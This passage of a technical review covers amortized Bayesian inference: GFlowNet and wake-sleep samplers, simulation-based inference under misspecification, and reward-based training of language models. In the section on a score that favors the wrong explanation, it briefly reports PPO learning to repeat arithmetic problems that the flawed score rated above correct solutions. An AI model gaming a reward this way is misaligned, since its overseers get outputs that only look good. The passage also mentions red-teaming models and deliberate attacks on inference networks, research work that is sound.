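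*A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) made a similar comparison for samplers that also estimate the strength of each arrow. It evaluated the sampled strengths by how probable they were under the exact posterior. That measure can't detect whether a sampler has missed a peak, because a sampler that always draws from one good peak will score well. The comparison of arrow probabilities is more informative about whether the sampler covers the whole posterior.

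All these graph experiments train a new sampler for each data set, so they do not test whether one network can handle many inputs. The data also come from the same family of models that the sampler assumes.

### Continuous targets

Whitammer and colleagues also tested a continuous target with eight equal peaks arranged in a circle. The sampler starts at the center and takes ten random steps. Finding all the peaks required exploration, and trajectory balance again fitted them best. Wake-sleep found all eight, but some were off-center and stretched. Two methods that used forward KL to learn the backward steps failed numerically early in training, even with a learning rate ten times lower.

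*Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) later applied the same loss to diffusion samplers, which turn noise into a sample through many small random steps. It also discusses VarGrad, a related loss that doesn't require learning Z. VarGrad measures how much the log of p(z, x) / q(z | x) varies across several hypotheses. This variance is zero if the sampler matches the posterior, but it is also zero if every hypothesis in the batch is the same. VarGrad therefore still relies on another source of hypotheses to reveal one that the sampler has dropped.

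The choice of loss was still under study in 2026, when Fawkes and Hartford proposed their family of losses for on-policy and off-policy training.

### When the world model learns too

The target stays fixed in the experiments with graphs and grids, but Hu and colleagues also trained world models together with their samplers, first on points in a plane. The points came from four groups, each with four smaller clusters at fixed offsets from the group's center. A point between two groups could belong to the right-hand cluster of one or the left-hand cluster of the other, so the group and the cluster depend on each other. The world model had to learn only where the groups were.

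| Sampler | Negative log-likelihood per point |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 5.79 |
| GFlowNet | 5.77 |
| Independent choices | 7.26 |

The true centers give 5.62. The world model put the groups in the wrong places when the sampler chose group and cluster independently. The GFlowNet, which chose the group first and then the cluster, did as well as the exact posterior. This supports the earlier argument that an overly simple sampler can distort the world model, although the results varied considerably over the 20 data sets, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1.

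They then learned a grammar of English from scratch. Drawing trees from the exact posterior gave 5.74 nats per word, and the full GFlowNet method gave 5.70, so using an approximate sampler did not measurably worsen the result. But this depended on updating the grammar only when the sampler's recent average loss was below a threshold. Without a threshold, the grammar tended to collapse, with most of its symbols receiving almost no probability. The exact threshold mattered little, as four different schedules all ended between 5.76 and 5.79.

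The threshold is a less drastic alternative to freezing the world model, which in effect waits for the sampler to catch up. But the threshold relies on the loss, which can be low even when the sampler has dropped a hypothesis.

The sleep objective did less well in joint learning than with a frozen grammar. Used alone, it gave 6.08 nats per word, compared with 5.70 for the full method. Hu and colleagues suggest that a changing target is hard to model without exploration. But removing exploration from the full method left the likelihood at 5.70, so the cause may be something else, perhaps that a grammar early in training generates sentences that look little like English.

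The 20-cluster experiment of Le and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They evaluated the sampler by comparing its cluster probabilities with those of the true posterior for 100 test numbers. When the world model started far from the truth, the sleep objective lost clusters even with 20 draws per number, because the extra draws came from the same faulty model. With 20 draws, reweighted wake-sleep kept all the clusters and learned the best world model. The importance weighted methods generally did worse as the number of draws grew.

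In another experiment, the hidden facts included how many handwritten digits appeared in a picture. Reweighted wake-sleep again improved with every increase in draws, while the best importance weighted method performed best at ten draws. A third experiment used networks of on-off units and up to 5,000 draws. The two methods learned almost equally good world models, but reweighted wake-sleep learned a much more accurate sampler. A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is accurate.

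A good fit to the text also doesn't show that the hidden structure is right. Hu and colleagues compared the trees from their grammars with trees drawn by human annotators, scoring agreement out of 100. The full method scored 35, and a method that summed over all trees exactly scored 40. They then added a temporary preference, early in training, for tree shapes like those the annotators drew. Agreement rose to 48, although the fit to the text became slightly worse, at 5.79 nats per word. As with the three worlds behind one source's record, information from outside the text helped choose among models that fit it about equally well. But the sampled trees also collapsed to a single branching pattern that is common in English, so some of the extra agreement may have come from this loss of variety.

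Hu and colleagues also trained a model of handwritten digits, with 16 hidden symbols per image, only on leading explanations, by replacing the sampler's random draws with its most probable choice at each step. Training was faster, but the negative log-likelihood rose by 1.3 to 2.0 nats, depending on the number of possible symbols. This increase is modest, but it might be larger for a world model of text, where a minority hypothesis such as copying can be the only explanation for certain details.

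### Real and generated inputs together

A sampler trained on a limited set of real inputs can fit them well but do worse on new ones. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) points out that a perfect world model would remove this problem, because it could generate unlimited new texts or images from the real distribution. An imperfect world model generates them from the wrong distribution, which is a reason to train on real inputs as well.

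The paper proposes reverse sleep, which trains on generated inputs with reverse KL instead of forward KL, and reports that it improves results on new inputs. The method should help with overfitting, but it loses the sleep objective's main protection for minority hypotheses, because the sampler again has to find them through its own draws.

Most of the evidence favors combining the two kinds of input. Bornschein and Bengio found that using both updates generally worked best across several network designs. In the joint grammar experiment, adding the sleep objective to training on real sentences improved the result from 5.91 to 5.70 nats per word. However, Le and colleagues found that using both updates on their models doubled the sampling required and brought only minor improvements.

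The size of the search space probably explains some of the disagreement over how to preserve coverage. Exploration and replay were enough for 29,000 causal graphs, but exploration barely helped with billions of parse trees, where examples generated by the world model helped enormously. A world model of text would have far more hidden combinations than either, so its sampler would probably need generated examples too. Those examples are useful only as far as they resemble real documents. In joint learning, the most successful runs also delayed updates to the world model until the sampler's loss was low. Researchers could check those results against an exact answer, but developers working with real text would have only the loss.

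## Networks trained on simulations and then given real data

Physicists, epidemiologists and neuroscientists already train inference networks entirely on simulated data and then apply them to real measurements. Their simulators are hand-written world models that stay fixed while the network trains, so the network's mistakes cannot affect them. But every simulator simplifies reality, and researchers have measured how the networks behave when those simplifications matter.

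### Neural posterior estimation

In these applications, the hidden facts z are the simulator's parameters, such as the infection rate in an epidemic, and x is the data, such as daily case counts. The standard method, neural posterior estimation, has four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with those parameters to produce data.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and train a network to give high probability to the parameters behind each simulated data set, by minimizing −log q(z | x).
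4. Give the trained network a real measurement. Its output is a distribution over the parameters.

Training an inference network on simulations is the sleep objective under another name. Many versions add a second network that first compresses the data into a short list of numbers, called summary statistics.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, show where the method makes its main assumption. Ideally, the network would have a low forward KL on the data that scientists will actually observe:

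Ideal loss = E over p_data(x) of E over p(z | x) of [ −log q(z | x) ]

Replacing p_data(x) with the simulator's p(x) turns this into the sleep loss, which needs only simulated pairs. However, the network then learns nothing directly about data that the simulator rarely or never produces.

### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

Networks make errors even when the simulator is right. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested neural posterior estimation and several alternatives on seven problems, including estimating the masses of two colliding black holes. The test data came from the simulator, so there was no mismatch between the simulator and the data. They measured coverage, which is how often a region given a certain probability, such as 95%, contains the correct parameters. If a network's 95% regions contain them less than 95%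 of the time, the network is overconfident.

Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets made this worse, but even large sets of up to 131,072 simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, although the average could still be overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence worse than underconfidence because wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) takes up the argument and concludes that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal than matching the posterior exactly. The same reasoning applies to minority hypotheses, such as a shared error. A sampler that gives this hypothesis too much probability may prompt an unnecessary check, which is less harmful than dropping the hypothesis and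 leaving no reason to check.

Hermans and colleagues point out that a network would have perfect coverage if it ignored the data and always returned the prior, so good coverage is not enough. A sampler for text could pass the same test by giving "compound C is safe" a probability of 0.5 whatever anyone wrote about it.

### Two errors under a wrong simulator

If the simulator is wrong, the exact posterior may be wrong about the world, and the network may also differ from the exact posterior. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) use an example simple enough to separate these errors. Their simulator draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The network infers that mean from only the average and standard deviation of the 100 numbers. To imitate a flawed simulator,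 they add noise to the test data. One noise level raises the true standard deviation to about 2.24.

The exact posterior depends only on the average of the numbers and is centered almost exactly on it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. But the average of the noisier data has a standard deviation of 0.22 across data sets, so the posterior's 95% interval contains the correct mean only about 62% of the time. The error is serious, but anyone who learns the true noise level can calculate its size and correct the simulator. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls the estimate that Markov chain Monte Carlo eventually reaches under a wrong model "wrong-yet-interpretable", because it is the set of parameters that brings the model closest to reality in KL divergence.

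The network's own error is much less predictable. In the simulator, the standard deviation of 100 numbers almost always falls between 0.8 and 1.2, and a value of 2.24 is about 17 standard deviations from the typical training value. At this noise level, Cannon and colleagues found that neural posterior estimation and a related method, which learns the likelihood instead, put their probability on completely separate ranges of the mean. Accuracy declined with every random seed, but in unpredictable ways. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for such methods, warns that the output may then not match any coherent Bayesian update.

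The standard deviation carries no information about the mean in this simulator, yet including it made the networks' inferences worse. The networks did better when given the 100 raw numbers. An irrelevant feature of the input can therefore spoil the inference. In a document about compound C, an unusual layout or dialect might do the same to a sampler.

Suppose a world model has no variable for whether one report copied another. After two reports that compound C is safe, it gives that claim a probability of 0.96, even if one report copied the other and the right probability is 0.83. If the sampler is faithful to the world model, it also outputs 0.96, and developers can trace the error to the missing variable. But if the reports are unlike any the world model generates, the sampler might output 0.3 or 0.999, and inspecting the world model would not explain why.

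### How far the networks stray

Cannon and colleagues ran three tasks, each with 50 simulated data sets at five levels of mismatch, and compared the networks' coverage with that of the exact posterior under the simulator. In one task, a model of financial volatility, they exaggerated 16 steps of a 100-step series to imitate a market shock. No method they tried was satisfactory at every level of mismatch in that task. Across the tasks, the networks generally became more overconfident and more erratic as the mismatch grew.

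More simulations helped to some extent. In the bell-curve task, Cannon and colleagues marked neural posterior estimation as unusable at three of the five levels with 1,000 training simulations, at one with 10,000 and at none with 100,000. Averaging several networks also helped, but not reliably. Approximate Bayesian computation, a much simpler method, performed well on two of the three tasks. It ran the simulator 100,000 times and kept the 1% of parameter draws whose output was closest to the test data. It probably did well because it cannot return a parameter value it has not tried, whereas a network can extrapolate to any value.

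Schmitt and colleagues measured the network's own error in a model of how quickly people make simple choices. They simulated 100 sets of reaction times and contaminated 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses from mind wandering, or both. For comparison, they fitted the same uncorrected model to the same data with Stan, a standard program for Markov chain Monte Carlo.

| Reaction times | Network's distance from Stan's posterior | How atypical the data look |
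|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% slow | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 10% fast | 2.66 | 2.68 |

Both columns use the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions match. When one response in ten was a fast guess, the network's error increased more than tenfold. Stan used the same wrong model, so the mistake in the model cannot account for this increase. Freezing the world model therefore leaves some risk in the sampler, which can still go wrong on unfamiliar data.

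### Recognizing unfamiliar data

The last column of the table comes from a check on the simulator that Schmitt and colleagues built into the network. During training, which requires no real data, an extra term in the loss pushes the summary statistics of simulated data toward a standard normal distribution. If the summaries of real data don't fit that distribution, the simulator probably fails to capture some feature of the data.

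Schmitt and colleagues generated case counts from versions of an early COVID-19 epidemic model with a component missing. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their test detected the mismatch from one series 63% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the missing component, and from five series nearly every time. The test did not detect a mismatch in Germany's actual figures for March and April 2020.

The size of the alarm is only a rough guide to the size of the error. In another test, a network learned to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, with the digit given. Extreme styles of these digits increased the alarm only from 0.026 to 0.165, but the network's error rose from 0.124 to 0.896. The unfamiliar digit 9 produced a much larger alarm, 2.470, but a smaller error, 0.693. In a bell-curve example, using four summary statistics instead of two made it possible to detect more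 kinds of mismatch, but made the network's estimates worse when those mismatches occurred.

A more basic limit is that the alarm only compares observed data with simulated data, so it cannot detect a world model that generates realistic text but wrongly treats every assertion as true. In the earlier example, the reliable, mixed and unreliable worlds all produce a source that asserts 60% of claims, so the alarm would not flag text from one of them when the network was trained on another. The alarm can still catch satire if the world model never generates it.

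### Allowing for errors in the data

Another approach is to model the difference between real and simulated data. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) treats an observation as simulator output plus an unknown error. Its method infers what the error-free data might have been, then runs the inference network on those reconstructions. It performed well on artificially misspecified examples where ordinary neural posterior estimation gave misleading and erratic posteriors.

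Inferring the error requires a new Markov chain Monte Carlo run for each observation, which loses much of the benefit of amortization. Schmitt and colleagues mention a psychology project that applied an inference network to more than a million data sets, which would have taken years with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

A less demanding version adds noise to the simulator's output before training. The noise is usually tiny but occasionally large, so the network learns to handle outliers. According to *BayesFlow 2*, this makes the network somewhat less accurate but much more tolerant of contaminated data.

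For text, the equivalent would be a world model that sometimes generates typing errors, bad translations and satire. Fewer documents would then be unfamiliar to the sampler. The world model would still need variables for motives, because random noise is a poor model of dishonesty, such as a seller always calling compound C safe.

### Bringing real data into training

Several other remedies use real data during training, and some also need the correct hidden values. *MA-SBI* (2026) lists three methods that rely on calibration pairs, which are real observations together with the parameters that produced them. For claims, the pairs would be documents whose claims somebody had checked in a laboratory. These pairs could correct a world model that too readily treats claims as true, as well as a faulty sampler. But labels based on readers' impressions would bring back the assertion-truth shortcut.

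In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs real data but no labels. It penalizes the network for using summary statistics that differ between real and simulated data. The method gave robust results on misspecified examples, and they also applied it to real radio measurements for which the simulator was known to be wrong. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that using the observed data in this way loses amortization. The same seems likely for the method in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly and Frazier, 2026), which weights the training examples toward those that resemble the particular observation.

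The penalty could be harmful with text because it would tend to make the sampler ignore details that the simulator cannot reproduce. One such detail is the misprint shared by the two reports on compound C, which is the best evidence of copying.

Self-consistency training avoids this problem by using the world model to score hypotheses about real data. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, add a penalty to the ordinary loss for variation in the ratio p(z, x) / q(z | x), which is constant when the network matches the posterior:

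Total loss = simulation loss + λ × average over real x of Var[ log p(z, x) − log q(z | x) ]

The variance is over several hypotheses z for the same observation, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The new term is essentially the VarGrad loss from work on diffusion samplers, with real observations as input. Both terms reach their minimum at the simulator's exact posterior, so adding real data affects which observations the network is accurate on, but the network is still trained to match the simulator's posterior.

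Mishra and colleagues first tested this on a bell-curve model with ten unknown means, using 1,024 simulations centered on zero. The ordinary network failed when the test data were centered on 2 or more, and its posterior shrank to almost zero width. With 32 unlabeled observations centered on 3, the network stayed accurate well beyond 3, and even four observations clearly improved its accuracy. In a version with two unknown means, adding noise to the simulator and aligning the summaries of real and simulated data both failed when the prior was wrong.

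They also modeled yearly changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. Averaged over the model's five parameters, the network's distance from Stan's posterior was 0.165 when it trained without real data. It fell to 0.120 with unlabeled data from four countries, 0.078 with eight and 0.011 with all fifteen. The evaluation used the same fifteen countries, so the last network had trained on every series in the test. The results with four and eight countries better indicate how the network would do on new documents, though they also include some countries from training.

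These remedies differ in what they take from real data and in what they teach the network:

| Remedy | Trains on real data | Needs correct hidden values | What the network should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for atypical data | No | No | The simulator's posterior |
| Noise in the simulator | No | No | The posterior of a noisier simulator |
| Penalized summary statistics | Yes | No | A posterior based on the remaining statistics |
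| Calibration pairs | Yes | Yes | A posterior corrected toward the labeled cases |
| Self-consistency | Yes | No | The simulator's posterior |

Self-consistency and penalized summaries both use observed inputs without making observed answers the target. Only self-consistency also keeps the simulator's posterior as the target, so of the remedies it comes closest to leaving errors in the world model as the only risk. If the world model assigns too much probability to documents' claims being true, self-consistency trains the sampler to do the same on real documents.

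The self-consistency loss may also fail to recover a minority hypothesis. In all their experiments, Mishra and colleagues drew the hypotheses for the variance from the network itself. If the draws are held fixed during each update, the average gradient of the variance is twice that of reverse KL, by the same argument as for on-policy trajectory balance. With their 32 draws per observation, a hypothesis that the network gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ would appear about three times in 100,000 updates. The simulation loss offers some protection because it trains the network on generated data that includes such hypotheses, but it protects least on the unfamiliar documents that self-consistency is meant to help with. Drawing some hypotheses from the prior, which Mishra and colleagues mention as an option, would help only if the prior produced the missing one often enough.

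The method also works best when the simulator's likelihood is known. With a learned likelihood, it still improved the results, but larger errors remained. If both the likelihood and the posterior are unknown, the new term can reach zero through posterior collapse, where the network returns the prior and the likelihood is the same for every hypothesis. Mishra and colleagues therefore keep another loss to train the likelihood. A frozen world model that gives p(z, x) for any document would avoid this problem.

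### Why training on synthetic tables works

Prior-data fitted networks are a more encouraging case. The best-known example is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 to predict missing values in one column of a small table, such as whether each patient has a disease. They trained it on millions of synthetic tables generated from randomly chosen causal structures. Given a real table with some of the column filled in, it predicts the rest in one pass. On small tables, it performs about as well as methods that train on each table separately.

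One likely reason is that its generator covers so many kinds of tables that real ones seldom fall outside its range. A scientific simulator usually describes one process, so real data can more easily differ from anything it produces. This suggests that a world model of text should generate a very wide variety of documents and sources, including implausible ones.

TabPFN also has an easier task. It predicts an observable column, and different causal structures often imply the same prediction, so it does not have to identify the right structure. Its developers can compare its predictions with real answers and change the generator if the predictions are poor. By contrast, the three worlds behind one source's record predict the same text, so a good fit to documents would not show whether a sampler is right about compound C.

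### From physical measurements to testimony

A scientific simulator usually draws on knowledge from outside the data. Physicists can calibrate a detector with a source whose properties they already know, and a simulator's equations define what a parameter such as an infection rate means. No comparable equations describe why people assert things. A world model would have to learn most of that from text, and its training would not guarantee that the variable labeled "compound C is safe" tracks whether the compound is safe rather than, for example, what regulators tend to say about it.

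A learned world model trains on real documents, so its text may resemble them more closely than a simple simulator's output resembles a real experiment. The inference network could then receive fewer unfamiliar inputs and make fewer unpredictable errors than the networks in these studies, but the exact posterior would be less trustworthy.

The studies also involve far fewer hidden variables than text would. A single document could depend on dozens of facts about its author, sources and subject, whereas Hermans and colleagues tested problems with at most three parameters. They expected networks to behave similarly or worse with more parameters.

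Unlike measuring instruments, people who write documents can try to influence the analysis. Schmitt and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on an inference network as a subtle form of misspecification. If companies learned that a sampler gave more weight to reports written in a certain style, they could write their own reports that way, and a world model trained on older documents would not account for this change.

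## Experiments with language models

A language model assigns a probability to any document, so it can serve as a ready-made world model if the hidden facts are also written as text. The hidden variable is then a string of words, and its probability depends on how likely people are to write it.

### Sampling the text between a question and its answer

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, split a document into a beginning X, a middle Z and an ending Y. X might be a question, Y its answer and Z the reasoning in between, which researchers call a chain of thought. The posterior over the missing middle is

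p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

Here XZY means the three strings joined together, and the sum covers every possible middle Z′. The language model can score any middle by computing p(XZY). Sampling a middle is harder because the model generates text from left to right, and a middle that follows naturally from X may not lead to Y.

The sampler starts as a copy of the language model. Training adjusts the copy, while the original stays fixed and acts as the world model, supplying the scores. The loss is a version of subtrajectory balance, which the earlier grammar experiments also used. It compares a short middle with a longer one that begins the same way, which extends the condition from the causal-graph experiments to any number of added words. P_B is 1 here because a string can be shortened from the end in only one way.

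Each training batch mixes strings from the current sampler, from a flattened version of it and from a replay buffer. The buffer discards its lowest-scoring strings as better ones arrive. That makes sense for finding good explanations, but the buffer is likely to discard minority explanations first because they score lower than the leading one.

### Results on five tasks

In the simplest task, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had to generate a random whole number between 0 and 100. The untuned model generated some numbers much more often than others, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. GFlowNet tuning reduced this to about 0.0001. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes expected reward, trained the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution skewed, because every valid number received the same reward. A GFlowNet-tuned model can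 therefore sample about a hundred equally good options almost equally often, at least when all of them are easy to find.

For the second task, the sampler wrote the next sentence after a prompt. Hu and colleagues wanted likely sentences, so they sharpened the target by raising each probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1. The sampler's sentences were more likely and more varied in meaning than those from diverse beam search, a method that extends several promising sentences at once. With five times the computation, beam search matched the sampler on likelihood but not on variety.

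Sharpening lowers the probability of minority hypotheses even when the sampler matches its target perfectly. In the compound C example, setting T = 0.5 would cut the probability of "false" from 1/6 to 1/26.

In the third task, the sampler wrote the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the results for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The sampler averaged 3.4, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and 2.4 for prompting alone. The original human sentences scored 4.3.

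The last two tasks had right and wrong answers. In one, the model judged whether a sentence about a movie was objective or subjective. It wrote ten short reasons, answered after each, and took a majority vote. In the other, it solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. Training covered problems with three or four numbers, so problems with five tested whether the method generalized.

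| Method | Reviews, 10 labeled examples | Reviews, 50 labeled examples | Arithmetic, 3 numbers | Arithmetic, 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3% | 65.8% | 35.5% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3% | 89.7% | 72.1% | 12.8% |
| PPO | not tested | not tested | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet tuning | 71.4% | 87.7% | 95.2% | 40.7% |

The arithmetic result depended heavily on worked solutions that people supplied. Hu and colleagues put 50 of them in the replay buffer before training. Accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 58.6% with ten solutions and to 22.6% with none. They suggest that good solutions are very hard to find without this help. The review task showed a similar effect. With 20 labeled examples, removing the initial reasons from the buffer lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 68.7%, and also removing the majority vote lowered it to 65.9%.

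### A score that favors the wrong explanation

Hu and colleagues also report the log scores of some arithmetic solutions. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the correct series of calculator steps scores −11.72, while a solution that just repeats the problem without using the calculator scores −2.39. PPO learned to produce such repetitions.

They attribute the GFlowNet's better results to matching the whole distribution instead of collapsing onto one peak, which makes it robust to errors in the score. But the gap of 9.33 nats means that an exact sampler would produce the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct solution, and sharpening the target would widen the gap. The trained sampler was therefore probably so accurate partly because it did *not* match the score, and the worked solutions in the buffer kept it close to correct reasoning. If so, training it longer toward the same target could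 make its answers worse.

These errors come from the world model. Hu and colleagues improved the scores somewhat by placing three worked examples before the text they were scoring. They say that their method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, so it does not address false statements or badly calibrated probabilities.

### Why a posterior over text is not enough

Suppose X is "Source A says compound C is safe" and the sampler must explain why source A said so. In the original example, the posterior probability that source A is indiscriminate (calls everything safe) is 1/3. But people who report a statement rarely add that its source is indiscriminate. If only 5% of the explanations in documents say so, a language model that fits those documents gives that explanation a probability of 0.05. A perfect sampler then also gives it 0.05, and its training never compares the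 explanation with source A's record.

The world model was itself trained directly on text, so ten thousand copies of source A's assertion could have shifted its scores before the sampler began training. Freezing the language model would preserve that shift.

The reasons the sampler wrote for movie reviews show that a phrase can be plausible without being a good explanation. For subjective sentences, its most common reason, at 26%, was that the review was "about a movie review", which sounds natural but explains almost nothing about why the sentence is subjective. For objective sentences, the most common reason was "about a factual event", at 11%.

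The answers used in training can also introduce the shortcut. Suppose a language model is asked whether compound C is safe, and it writes a favorable reason 60% of the time and an unfavorable one 40% of the time. It answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after a favorable reason and 0.1 after an unfavorable one, so its overall probability of "yes" is 0.58. If the training answer is "yes", the posterior probability of a favorable reason is 0.54 / 0.58, or 0.93. A sampler that learns this posterior will then answer "yes" to the same question with probability 0.84. This is desirable for arithmetic, where the training answers are correct, but if the answer is only what somebody asserted, the sampler learns to generate reasons for believing it.

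In the review task, Hu and colleagues also trained the language model on the sampler's reasons. They describe this as one round of variational expectation-maximization, in which a sampler infers the hidden variable and a second step fits the model to the result. This procedure resembles the wake step. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with ten labeled examples, fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with twenty, and rose from 87.7% to 89.9% with fifty. The labels came from the data set and did not depend on anyone's honesty, so the results do not show what would happen with disputed claims. The wake-sleep calculation suggests that fitting the language model to credulous reasons would make it more credulous.

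A stronger model than GPT-J would probably score arithmetic far better. It would also be better at reproducing a mistake that most writers share.

### Proofs that a computer can check

If a program can check the answer, the score can be tied to something other than text. *Proof Flow* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied GFlowNet tuning to proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Every finished proof received the maximum score, however unusual it looked, so an exact sampler would give all finished proofs of a theorem the same probability. A step that Lean rejected led to a very low score. A model trained on human proofs scored unfinished proofs, which brings back some preference for the usual way of writing them.

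A model of about 350 million parameters was trained on 1,000 theorems and tested on 20 others, with 30 seconds of search for each. After GFlowNet tuning, it solved substantially more theorems than the original model. Supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded that result, even though every GFlowNet run had also trained on the human proofs. Two of the GFlowNet versions peaked at nine solved theorems about two-thirds of the way through training and then got worse. The version that replayed old proofs became unstable partway through training.

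Twenty theorems are too few to rank the methods with much confidence. Ho and colleagues suspect that the original model rarely found several different proofs of the same theorem, in which case there was little variety for a variety-preserving loss to keep. A checker can correct the world model's assessment of a proof, but only after the sampler has written that proof. Most claims about compounds or companies have no such checker.

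### How rewards remove minority solutions

Much of the later work trains language models to reason by rewarding correct answers. A common objective is

average reward − β × KL(q || reference)

where the reference is the model before this training and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model to it. The best response distribution is

q(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) explains that this target distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. On-policy training then minimizes reverse KL to that posterior, so it can miss a solution. But the target itself may give a minority solution almost no probability, and then better optimization will not help.

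For example, suppose the reference gives the leading solution a probability of 0.82 and a minority solution 0.18. If both have a reward of 1, the target keeps these proportions for any penalty β. If the minority solution's reward is 0.9 instead, its share depends strongly on β.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the corresponding solution when the penalty uses forward KL, KL(reference || q):

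q(i) = β × reference(i) / (λ − reward(i))

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting the same numbers into the two formulas gives these shares for the minority solution:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.017 |

With the reverse KL penalty, the minority share falls exponentially as the reward gap grows relative to β. With forward KL, it falls roughly in proportion to β divided by the gap. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* correctly concludes that neither penalty prevents collapse if the gap is large enough, but in the second row, forward KL leaves the minority over a thousand times more probability. A later search could still find a solution with probability 0.017.

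*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the reward objective and argues that the KL term only works against the collapse. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If training treats the divided reward as a constant in each update, the average gradient is that of forward KL toward this reward-proportional distribution. The method would then share forward KL's difficulty with outcomes that the model almost never produces.

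The results also depend on what the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. The natural target is the reference model restricted to its valid answers. Reverse KL to this target is infinite for any model that gives some probability to an invalid answer, as language models typically do, whereas forward KL is still finite. The usual objective approaches the target by using a small β. The paper predicts that a small β will make a network that can't represent the target exactly concentrate on a few answers that are very likely to be valid. This prediction is theoretical, but it follows the same pattern as the sampler that drew T and S separately and dropped the shared error.

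A model can have a low reverse KL to its reference even after losing some of the reference's ways of reasoning. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL between the trained model and its reference. Training penalized reverse KL, and increasing β reduced it sharply, but forward KL fell much more slowly. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had abandoned ways of reasoning that the reference still used, and attributes a decline in performance to their loss.

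### Losses that try to keep several solutions

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used trajectory balance to make the probability of a response depend on its reward, instead of maximizing reward. They compared it with PPO and with GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same question, on six sets of mathematics problems. With a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 48.4% for FlowRL, 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, in the same order. FlowRL also did best on three coding benchmarks.

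GPT-4o-mini then rated the variety of each method's solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. FlowRL's rating was nearly twice that of PPO, the next best. This greater variety did not lower average accuracy, but results differed between benchmarks. On AMC 2023, another competition, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

It is less clear that FlowRL keeps solutions in the intended proportions. To make training stable on long responses, Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities in the loss by the length of the response, but they do not divide the reward. For responses of equal length L, zero loss then requires

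q(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp(L × β × reward)

In this formula, a larger β puts more weight on the reward. They use β = 15, so with 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.001 in the normalized reward changes the relative probability by a factor of about three million. Solutions with exactly equal rewards and lengths keep their original proportions. Training may stop well short of this optimum, so the sampler could be more varied than its loss implies.

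*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a different criticism, that FlowRL still minimizes reverse KL and can still drop solutions. This agrees with the earlier analysis of on-policy trajectory balance. FlowRL does reuse some responses, but they come from a recent version of the same model, and the weights that correct for their age stay close to 1. FlowRL's gain in variety over PPO and GRPO probably comes mainly from the different target, not from better exploration.

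Bartoldson and colleagues move further off-policy. Several copies of the model generate responses and store them in a shared buffer while another machine trains on the stored responses. The loss is the VarGrad form of trajectory balance, with 20 responses per question in some experiments. On grade-school mathematics problems, the method reached accuracy comparable to the best alternative nearly 50 times faster. When the task was to summarize online posts, a reward model scored its summaries above the reference summaries 86% of the time, the same rate as for PPO.

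Using more of the older responses sometimes lowered the success rate. On summaries, it was 80% when 60% of the training questions used the most recent responses and 82% at 50%, but it dropped to 67% at 40%. Bartoldson and colleagues measured variety only when training a model to find inputs that provoke bad responses from another model. In that setting, keeping more old data increased variety but lowered the success rate.

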